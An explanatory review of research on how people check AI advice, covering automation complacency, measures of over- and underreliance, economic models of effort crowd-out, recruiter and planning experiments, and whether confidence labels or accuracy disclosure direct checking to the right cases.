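# How Confidence Displays and Graded Disclosure Affect Human Checking of AI Advice

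## What does it mean to monitor AI advice, and how is it measured?

AI advice is output from an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a factual question or a suggested diagnosis, that a person may use in making a decision. The person keeps the final decision, but this protects against the system's mistakes only if the person notices them, and often people do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Designers have tried to counter this bias by changing how advice appears on the screen. Some displays tell the user how confident the AI is, while others release the AI's information gradually or hold part of it back. Studies can test whether such designs keep people checking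 without losing the benefit of advice that is usually right, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as checking.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people an online survey of six questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. One question asked which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The chatbot answered Venezuela and linked to sources, but the correct answer is Colombia. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search on the question in a new tab. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could then choose Venezuela without checking and lose only a ten-pence reward.

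Monitoring is whatever the person does to find out whether Venezuela is right before choosing it. It is a continuing effort, and part of it is mental and can't be recorded, such as rereading the answer or comparing it with something half remembered. Verification is one observable act of monitoring, such as opening a link or running a search. If the person picks Venezuela, they are overrelying on the chatbot by accepting wrong advice. If the chatbot had correctly answered Colombia and the person rejected it, that would be underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

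Yazan and colleagues found that the search button did not eliminate either error. Some participants checked every answer and others never checked. Differences between people, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, explained this more than differences between answers did. The paper treats constant checking as a sign of underreliance, but it seems better to separate the two. Someone who opens three sources and then accepts a correct answer has relied on it appropriately, if slowly, and checking every answer is sensible with a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

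The stakes of checking AI advice can be higher than ten pence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six case citations made up by a language model. Searching for any one of the six would have counted as verification, and would probably have been enough to expose the problem.

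A confidence display is any number, word, colour or highlight that tells the user how likely the AI's output is to be right. One example is a bar under a chatbot's answer, partly red to show that the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is 60%. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such a bar on people answering medical questions, along with a version that shaded individual words in red. The numbers behind a display are poorly calibrated if they don't match the AI's actual accuracy, and they discriminate poorly if they don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

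Graded disclosure is the wider practice of releasing the AI's information in levels of detail, levels of warning or successive steps. The survey page might replace the percentage with a coarse signal, such as a red, yellow or green mark. It might show the sources first and the word "Venezuela" a minute later. The chatbot might give no answer to questions it handles badly, which researchers call abstention. An organisation might let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to people, which is called selective automation.

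### Automation complacency

The concern that people stop checking automated systems predates chatbots. It comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from investigations of aviation accidents in which pilots had not watched an automated system closely enough. Researchers in that field call this complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that definitions vary but generally share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than they should, and they miss failures as a result. Both experts and novices show complacency.

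The third element is awkward because it counts operators as complacent only if they missed a failure, so two operators with identical checking habits can be classified differently because only one of their machines failed. Merritt and colleagues report that some researchers consider this circular and would rather compare how often a person checks with how often they should. This comparison suits AI advice better because most unchecked advice turns out to be right, leaving no missed error to count. But it requires working out the appropriate rate of checking, which depends on how often the system errs, how serious an error would be and how much effort a check takes.

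High reliability makes complacency more likely because checks rarely find errors. Suppose every check exposes an error if there is one. About one check in ten finds an error when a system errs once in ten cases, but when it errs once in a thousand, the operator makes about 999 fruitless checks for every useful one, and each takes as long as before. Meanwhile, the operator has other work that visibly suffers when neglected. Attention therefore drifts away from checking, which may even be rational, an idea that economic models of effort formalize.

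The experiments that Merritt and colleagues review are fairly consistent with this account. People caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable, but only when a manual task competed for their attention. Eye-tracking studies found that operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two groups of researchers tried to fix this by moving that part to the centre of the screen, but it did not work. This suggests that a better display may not fix overreliance, because people can fail to attend to information in plain view. Low reliability is not a remedy either, since people detected fewer failures even with a fairly unreliable system than when they did the task by hand.

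People who trust a system more tend to monitor it less, but trust is a poor measure of monitoring. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people how often they would check various automated systems under a heavy workload. General trust in machines predicted the answers less well than specific attitudes to monitoring, which had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency. The situations were imagined and the answers self-reported, so the figure is only suggestive. Still, the finding is a reason to record what people do instead of asking them how they feel about the machine.

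### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual method comes from research on advice between people. A "judge" answers a question, receives a recommendation from an "advisor", and then keeps or changes that answer. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of studies with an AI as the advisor to around 2020. The three-step form is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 took an initial judgement before showing the advice. Four showed the advice from the outset, and some of those also included a three-step version.

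Without a first judgement, made before seeing the advice, researchers can't distinguish people who followed the advice from people who reached the same answer independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can also use the person's own prediction to calculate how well an ideal combination of human and AI information would have done, and compare the real decisions with that benchmark. But making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is itself a way of delaying advice, and may well change how they treat it. In the biodiversity question, the chatbot's answer was on the page from the start, as it usually is in ordinary use, and Yazan and colleagues did not record a first judgement.

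The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changes their initial answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

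Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. All of these measure how far people followed the AI, whether or not it was right.

The importance of that omission is easy to underestimate. Suppose two people, A and B, each receive an AI's advice on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 90 of them.

| | Accepts the advice | Rejects the advice |
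|---|---|---|
| **Advice right (90 cases)** | Appropriate reliance: A 90, B 81 | Underreliance: A 0, B 9 |
| **Advice wrong (10 cases)** | Overreliance: A 0, B 9 | Appropriate reliance: A 10, B 1 |

A and B each answer 100 questions with advice from an AI that is right on 90 of them, and both agree with the AI 90 times. A accepts all the correct advice, rejects all the wrong advice, and gets every question right. B accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so B is equally likely to accept good and bad advice. B gets 82 questions right, eight fewer than if B had accepted everything. An experimenter can see this difference by measuring agreement separately for correct and wrong advice.

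Even the split table doesn't show whether A or B checked the advice. A may have opened a source for every question or may just know the subject, while B may have checked nothing or may have checked everything and misread it.

Recording a person's initial answer also helps show whether the advice influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Two rates summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they began right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because reliance can't be inferred from them.

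Dropping cases where the person already agreed with the advice is awkward for studying monitoring. Suppose someone wrongly believed the answer was Venezuela, and the chatbot agreed. The advice didn't change their answer, so in the narrow sense there was no reliance to measure. Yet they accepted a wrong answer that one search might have corrected, and the chatbot's agreement gave them less reason to search. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts this as overreliance, which matches the plain definition of accepting wrong advice. The two conventions can give different overreliance rates for the same data, so it helps to know which one an experiment used.

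### Recording the checking itself

To measure whether people check AI advice, an experiment has to give them a way to check it and record what they do. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists the usual measures: search queries, sources opened, the variety of those sources, and actions that compare one source with another. Earlier studies often asked participants after each question whether they had looked anything up. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded every web address participants visited, so they could count visits and separate ordinary websites from other AI tools.

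Time on task is easy to record but hard to interpret. A slow answer may reflect careful comparison, confusion about the display, or an interruption such as a phone call. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that time alone does not show that someone was thinking, and it also distinguishes opening a page from understanding it.

Browsing logs suggest that people rarely use the simplest way to check an AI summary, which is to click a source it cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 panel members. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of the results, and people clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. These figures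 don't measure overreliance, because many of the summaries were presumably right, many of the questions were presumably trivial, and people can test a summary against what they already know without clicking on anything.

A logged check doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting additional AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but traditional web search was not. This is probably partly because they built the questions around misleading search results. They also cite five earlier experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as clicks, and report them separately.

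### When the advice is a page of text

A chatbot's output is often a plan or a draft that people can accept in part, so agreement with it has no clear meaning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, and planting errors to see which users catch them.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could press a button beside the text box to get a plan from GPT-4. Everyone who pressed it for a given event saw the same plan, from which the researchers had deleted one important step. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that such systems make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information.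 They also paid $10 to the writer of the most complete plan for each event.

Participants asked for the AI's advice 81% of the time. On a standard measure of textual similarity, 53% of the plans they submitted after taking advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 5% of plans written without it. The missing step appeared in 15% of plans from people who had taken advice and 30% of plans from people who had declined it. However, participants chose whether to take advice, and those who declined were more confident in their own planning and may have been better at it.

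A second study ruled out that explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 300 new participants to receive advice on two of the four events or none, and this time cut three steps from each of the AI's plans. Copying was less common, with 25% of advised plans above the 80% mark. The gap in missing steps was also smaller but remained. People who saw the advice supplied 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for those who worked alone. Despite the missing steps, people who saw the advice also ended up more confident in the AI's information than those who did not.

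Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people who took advice failed to check it thoroughly. That is plausible, but the researchers did not record any checking. They relied on the contents of the finished plans, as scored by another run of GPT-4, and people who worked alone had no AI text to check. The second study shows that seeing an incomplete plan made people less likely to think of what was missing. This could happen because they skimmed the plan, or because they read it carefully but a tidy list of steps made the task feel finished. Any remedy would also have to preserve the benefit of advice, since plans written with it covered about 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written alone.

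### What a display would have to change

The planning experiments had a warning on the screen from the start, but it clearly was not enough. A more informative display could affect people in several different ways that produce similar agreement rates.

A display might change how much users check. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and has time to check ten. If they choose at random, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, they will catch one error on average. A display that leads them to check 20 doubles both that average and the work of checking. With enough checking, the advice stops saving any time.

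Or it might change which cases they check. If the same ten checks all fell on wrong answers, they would catch all ten errors. People target their checks this way to a small extent without help. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions about videos and could ask an AI assistant, watch the relevant passage, or do both. With short videos, participants asked the AI and then checked the video in 7.9% of responses when the assistant was helpful and in 15.7% when it was deceptive. Some wrong answers evidently looked wrong to participants, but most did not prompt this kind of check.

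Finally, a display may change only how often people agree with the advice. They accept it when the confidence number is high and refuse it when the number is low, without checking the advice itself. This may still improve their decisions if the number is a good guide, but they are then relying on the display to catch errors, and any error it misses will get through. Villavicencio and colleagues, who logged clicks and searches separately from answers, found that agreement and checking can change independently. One of their displays raised agreement with no significant drop in checking, and another reduced checking without changing agreement. An experiment that recorded only agreement would have missed the second effect. Any display should therefore be judged by whether it changes how much people check, which cases they check, or only how often they agree.

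## Why can accurate advice lead people to check less?

Checking takes time and effort, and it is only worth doing if it might improve the decision. Accurate advice makes an improvement less likely, so people who receive it may gather less information of their own. This effect, effort crowd-out, can occur even when people are not lazy and judge the AI's accuracy correctly.

Suppose someone earns £1 for correctly judging whether a claim is true, and at first has no idea. Looking it up always settles the question but takes effort that they value at 20p. A guess earns 50p on average, so looking the claim up gains them another 50p and is well worth the effort. Now they receive advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. Accepting it would earn 75p on average, so checking gains only 25p. That is still more than 20p, so they keep checking and are always right. If the AI improves to 90%, checking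 gains only 10p, so they stop.

This person now earns an average of 90p per question, up from 80p after the cost of checking. But one in ten of their answers is now wrong, whereas none were before. The better AI has made their decisions worse, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was and chose sensibly. A later section describes research that measured this kind of crowd-out in fact-checking.

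In practice a person's own work is fallible too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple rule for that case. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's advice when

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Here $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the person's own work are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the effort, and $\gamma+\beta$ is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong decision. Suppose the person would be right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the effort costs 10p. With £1 at stake, the threshold is 85%, so the person accepts the AI's advice despite knowing that it is less accurate than their own work. With £10 at stake, the threshold rises to 94%, so they do the work themselves. Raising the stakes is therefore a possible remedy, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse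 Paradox* (2026) proves that if payment depends only on observed accuracy, sustaining any effort becomes increasingly expensive as the AI improves.

### Inattention and misplaced trust

People may accept advice without opening a source for different reasons. One is inattention, where the person would have checked if they had kept their mind on the task, like the operators who missed a failure displayed in the middle of the screen. Another is misplaced trust, which is a false belief about the AI. In the £1 example, someone who thinks that a 75% AI is right 90% of the time will stop checking and earn 75p per question instead of 80p.

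Both of these people would change their behaviour if they saw the situation clearly. A person whose checking has been crowded out already sees it clearly, and has decided that avoiding the occasional error isn't worth the effort of checking. A reminder might help with inattention, and a true accuracy figure with misplaced trust, but neither would restore crowded-out checking. In the example, a true figure of 90% led the person to stop checking. To start again, the person would need an easier check, a larger stake, or some indication of which answers are most likely to be wrong.

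Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model the difference between crowd-out and misplaced trust. A worker divides limited capacity among projects, and an AI contributes to each one. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI leads them to put less effort into each project and take on more projects, and total output rises. If they overestimate the AI, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If they underestimate it, total output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

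Crowd-out isn't necessarily harmless, even when people judge the AI correctly. In this model, the saved effort goes into other projects, where it counts as output. But a patient gains nothing from the time a doctor saved on their diagnosis unless the doctor spends it on them in some other way. Higher total output therefore doesn't show whether individual decisions get better or worse.

### A model of costly checking

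Economists study this question with rational inattention, a theory that grew out of Christopher Sims's work on the effort of processing information. It assumes that people can't attend to everything, so they choose to focus where they expect attention to be most useful. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice that arrives before a person decides how much to check.

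The person in their model starts with a prior, a probability for each possible state of the world. The person updates these probabilities after receiving the advice, chooses how much further information to buy, and then acts. The person is Bayesian, meaning they update their beliefs correctly, and knows how accurate the AI is.

Gross utility is the expected payoff of the final decision, and net utility is that payoff minus the cost of checking. The person maximises net utility, but Chen and colleagues judge the advice by gross utility, because organisations often evaluate decisions separately from the effort behind them. In the £1 example, moving from the 75% AI to the 90% AI raised net utility from 80p to 90p but lowered gross utility from £1 to 90p.

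Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient's condition is low-risk with probability 0.3, contraindicated (treatment would do harm) with probability 0.6, and severe with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1 if the condition is low-risk, −3 if contraindicated, and 3 if severe. Not treating is always worth 0.

With no further information, treatment has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2, so the doctor would treat nobody. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.6, because the doctor could treat the low-risk and severe patients and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues set the price of a check by how much uncertainty it removes on average. They measure uncertainty here by Shannon entropy,

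$$H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\log \mu(x)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain. At the prior it is about 0.90, so finding out every patient's condition for certain would cost more than the 0.6 it is worth. The doctor's best plan is to run cheaper, imperfect tests that cost 0.244 per patient. Gross utility is then 0.364, and net utility is 0.120.

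Now the doctor gets an AI that reports, without error, whether the condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats the patient and has no reason to test. If it isn't, the probabilities become one third low-risk and two thirds contraindicated, and the doctor neither tests nor treats. Because the doctor now never tests, gross and net utility are both 0.300. The doctor is better off because net utility has risen from 0.120, but gross utility has fallen 17.6%, from 0.364.

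The treatment rates show who loses. For 1,000 patients they work out as follows.

| Condition | Patients | Value of treating each | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

The AI finds 14 severe cases that the doctor would have missed, and 9 contraindicated patients avoid a harmful treatment. Together these improvements are worth about 69. But 133 low-risk patients no longer get a treatment worth 1 to each of them.

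The doctor could still test for these patients, but testing is no longer worthwhile. Before the advice, the same tests found both severe and low-risk patients, and finding the severe ones was most of the reason to test. With entropy costs and a default of not treating, some testing is worthwhile exactly when the average of $e^{u}$ across the states is above 1, where $u$ is the payoff from treating. At the prior, the average is 2.85, and the severe state accounts for 2.01 of it. Once the AI has correctly ruled out that state, the average is 0.94 and the doctor stops testing.

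Chen and colleagues show that the result survives small changes to the numbers. They also give a general criterion for when such harm is possible. Let $G(\mu)$ be the gross utility that results when a person starts from belief $\mu$ and then checks as much as suits them. Advice replaces the prior $\mu_0$ with a new belief $\mu_y$, which occurs with probability $\alpha_y$, and these new beliefs average out to the prior. The effect of the advice on decision quality is therefore

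$$\Delta G = \sum_y \alpha_y\, G(\mu_y) - G(\mu_0)$$

If $G$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, this is never negative, so no advice can lower expected decision quality, whatever the prior. If $G$ is not convex, there is some prior at which advice with only two possible messages lowers it. In the treatment example, $G$ is 3 when the doctor knows that the condition is severe and 0 when they know that it isn't, which averages to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.300. At the prior, $G$ is 0.364, which is above the straight line between those two points.

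With entropy costs, advice can never lower the doctor's net utility, but with some other cost formulas it can. Using a different measure of uncertainty, prior and signal, Chen and colleagues construct a case in which advice lowers gross utility by 22.5% and net utility by 21.1%. The doctor could still run the same tests as without advice, so the advice can only hurt them by making those tests more expensive. Real tests don't usually become more expensive when a doctor learns something, so this case seems less worrying than the first.

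### When advice can't lower decision quality

The harm in the treatment example requires three states. Chen and colleagues prove that with only two states, advice never lowers a Bayesian's expected decision quality in this model, whatever the available actions and payoffs.

With two states, a belief is a single number, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant. Suppose a doctor finds it worthwhile to keep testing until this probability drops below 10% or rises above 90%. If they start at 50% and advice moves them to 70%, they still test until they reach one of those limits. Their final decision is as reliable as it would have been without the advice, and they need less testing. If the advice moves them to 95%, they stop at once, already more certain than their own tests would have made them. With three states this reasoning fails, because advice can make a person certain about one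 thing and stop them from finding out about another.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, had already reached this conclusion for a narrower class of problems, with two states, two actions and equal stakes. Advice doesn't always reduce effort in their model, either. The 2020 working version reports that accurate machine input can lead people to exert more effort when they are under the most strain, for instance from time pressure. A plausible case is a hurried radiologist who thinks there is a 3% chance that a scan shows anything, which is too low to justify a close look. If an AI flags the scan and the chance rises to 30%, a close look becomes worth the time.

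The protection for two-state problems does not cover the £1 example, where the claim was either true or false but the better AI still lowered accuracy from 100% to 90%. The difference is in the cost of checking. Chen and colleagues let people buy as much or as little information as they like, at a price that depends on how uncertain they are, whereas looking up the claim cost 20p and was all or nothing. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, uses a model of this second kind, in which a recruiter either accepts an AI's signal about a candidate or pays a fixed cost to learn the truth. The recruiter makes perfect decisions with a useless AI, by always checking, and with a flawless one, but makes worse decisions with anything in between. Many real checks are closer to this model, since a person either opens the source or doesn't, so two-state problems are probably less safe in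 practice than the theorem implies.

Whether advice can lower decision quality also depends on the stakes. Under entropy costs, it never does so when the task is to put a case in the right category and every category matters equally, however many categories there are. But it can when there are four categories of unequal importance. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a correct answer is worth 30 in three urgent categories and 5 in a routine one. Advice that often points towards the routine category leads the person to choose it much more often and to look less carefully for the urgent ones. The cost of checking falls by almost half and gross utility by only 0.6%, which many organisations would consider a good trade-off.

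### Why better or clearer advice can hurt

More information does not always improve decisions, so a designer cannot assume that telling people more will help. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers gross utility and then raises it.

In the treatment example, suppose the AI reports only "severe" or "not severe", and does so for a randomly chosen share of patients. As that share grows from none to all, gross utility falls linearly from 0.364 to 0.300, because the doctor tests fewer and fewer patients. Suppose the AI then gives a full diagnosis for some patients, again chosen at random, and still reports only "severe" or "not severe" for the others. As more patients receive a full diagnosis, gross utility rises from 0.300 towards 0.600, the value of perfect decisions. It returns to 0.364 when about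 21% of patients receive one. Below that level, the AI's reports stop the doctor from testing but don't make up for the information the tests would have provided.

Advice that is easier to understand can make decisions worse for the same reason. In an extension of the model, people have to spend effort to interpret the advice. If that takes more effort than running their own tests, they ignore the advice, and their decisions are as good as without it. If it takes no effort, they use the advice and may stop testing. In the treatment example, making the AI's report easy to read could lower gross utility from 0.364 to 0.300.

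Gross utility may be lowest when advice takes moderate effort to interpret. In another of their numerical examples, it is 3.71 without AI, 3.47 when interpreting the advice takes no effort, and 3.45 when it takes moderate effort. With moderate effort, the person absorbs less of the advice but still doesn't go back to checking.

These results show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. Chen and colleagues chose the payoffs and probabilities to produce it, and real people are not perfect Bayesians who know exactly how reliable their AI is. Still, the advice in the treatment example is a simple two-level alarm that designers might well build, and because it is never wrong, an evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss the problem. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations also record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records, and check whether coarse recommendations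 and confidence flags suppress them.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI reduces human effort in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided which applicants to interview. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. He had built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he could compare each decision with the applicant's score. He paid recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

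He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters reviewed four résumés alone and eight with the AI, learning after each decision whether it was correct. The main results cover the remaining 32 résumés, on which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

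Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the 85% AI took about as long, while those with the 75% AI took roughly ten seconds longer. The better AI therefore reduced effort compared with the worse one, but there is no sign that it did so compared with working alone. Instead, the weaker AI seems to have added work. Recruiters may have spent the extra time checking more thoroughly, or puzzling over recommendations that didn't match their own impression.

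The experiment also measured checking more directly, by counting the buttons recruiters clicked to reveal sections of each résumé. Recruiters without AI clicked about eight times per résumé, and the difference in clicks between the 75% and 85% groups was too small to distinguish from chance. A recent summary, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, describes the group with the weaker AI as verifying the AI's claims. The time data are consistent with that description, but the click data provide little support for it.

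Dell'Acqua's best-known claim is that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. Whether this holds depends on how he measured accuracy. On the simple measure of whether the recruiter made the right choice, the groups scored as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% |

The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Recruiters with the weaker AI may therefore have judged better when to be confident, without making noticeably better choices.

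In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) objects that the experiment leaves out the obvious alternative of removing the recruiters. The 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time. His figures match Dell'Acqua's results. They imply that for every 100 résumés, recruiters overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than incorrect ones, so underreliance lowered accuracy more than correcting wrong advice raised it. Even the group that knew its AI was almost always right followed it only about 85% of the time.

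This objection seriously weakens the claim that better AI led to worse decisions because people stopped trying. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always reveals the truth, but in his experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so there is little reason to expect that more effort would have corrected many of the AI's mistakes. The objection affects the finding about time less, and Collins himself considers that finding more likely to replicate.

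He also points out that the groups received different descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Any of these differences might have affected how long recruiters spent. If the wording was responsible, a more cautious description of the better AI might have been enough to keep people working.

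Removing the recruiters makes sense for this task because they had little to contribute: they judged a single skill from a short résumé, and the AI was better at it. The case for removing people is weaker when they have access to information that the AI lacks, as a doctor does when she can examine the patient or order another test. In the treatment example, an AI acting alone on its report of whether the illness was severe would have produced a gross utility of 0.300, while a doctor testing without AI reached 0.364.

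## Does showing a confidence score direct checking to the right cases?

A confidence score for each answer could restore some of the checking that people stop doing when advice is usually accurate, because it shows which answers are most worth checking. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time, each claim has £1 at stake, and looking one up costs 20p. Someone who knows only the 90% figure never checks, and earns £90 on 100 claims. Now suppose a score divides the claims into 80 on which the AI is right 97.5% of the time and 20 on which it is right 60% of the time. Checking one of the 80 gains 2.5p on average, which is less than the 20p cost, but checking one of the 20 gains 40p. Someone who checks only those 20 gets 98 claims right and earns £94 after the cost of checking.

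The benefit disappears if people respond to a low score by rejecting the advice instead of checking it. Each claim is either true or false, so rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one. Someone who rejects all 20 low-scoring answers gets 8 claims right, instead of the 12 they would have got by accepting them. Their total falls to 86, four fewer than if they had ignored the scores.

The example also assumes that looking a claim up always settles it. However, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people in an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

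### Disclosing the system's overall accuracy

A single accuracy figure for the whole system can correct misplaced trust, but it can't tell people which answers to check.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this on 545 Americans, using transcripts of the 1950s television show *To Tell the Truth*. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants tried to pick the one telling the truth. They guessed on five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this figure before deciding whether to switch.

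| AI's accuracy | Switched, figure hidden | Switched, figure shown | Final accuracy, figure hidden | Final accuracy, figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Participants who did not see the figure expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts in five, whichever AI they had. This was about right for the good AI, so only people with a poor one learned something new from the true figure, and they switched less.

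Switching less did not clearly make them more accurate. With the worst adviser, final accuracy was almost the same whether or not participants knew the figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that disclosure prevented a loss of accuracy, but they compared each group's final answers with its own first guesses, and the group without the figure started somewhat better. Each adviser also came with a different set of transcripts, and people did worst on the worst adviser's set, so relying on their own judgment was little help.

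People can also give too little weight to a high accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and only 49.8% after seeing its answers, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. A fictitious lie detector, with a stated accuracy of either 54% or 89%, gave a verdict and a confidence score for each account. People followed the detector more closely when its stated accuracy was higher. But they departed further from verdicts with higher confidence scores, especially accusations of lying.

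Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. Part of the result may instead arise because people often avoid extreme answers, and the most confident verdicts lay near the ends of a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers also assigned the scores at random, so a high score didn't indicate that the verdict was right. The experiment therefore shows that people don't automatically defer to a confident machine, but it doesn't show how they would use a score that reflected accuracy.

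### Two experiments that found no net benefit

A fairer test needs scores that separate better advice from worse. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students such scores in a simulated military task. On each mission, the student chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send by comparing how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how visible it would be to others. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain could change its value. An automated aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to decide, then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. Each student completed 200 missions and could earn up to A$30 for good performance.

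About half the students also saw a label on each recommendation, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the figures were accurate. The labels made no overall difference. Students with labels accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them. Decision times, perceived workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

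The students did respond to the labels, though. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they took roughly a second longer and found the mission more demanding. They rejected 74% of wrong advice on these missions, compared with 64% when the Recommender was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the right advice, 87% compared with 91%.

The following table shows the effect of these shifts over 100 missions. A decision is correct if the student accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The researchers assigned the labels at random within each kind of advice, so students who could not see the labels should have done equally well under either one.

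| Label | Advice | Missions | Correct decisions, labels hidden | Correct decisions, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | Right | 45 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Highly confident | Wrong | 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Somewhat confident | Right | 30 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Somewhat confident | Wrong | 20 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **84.3** | **85.1** |

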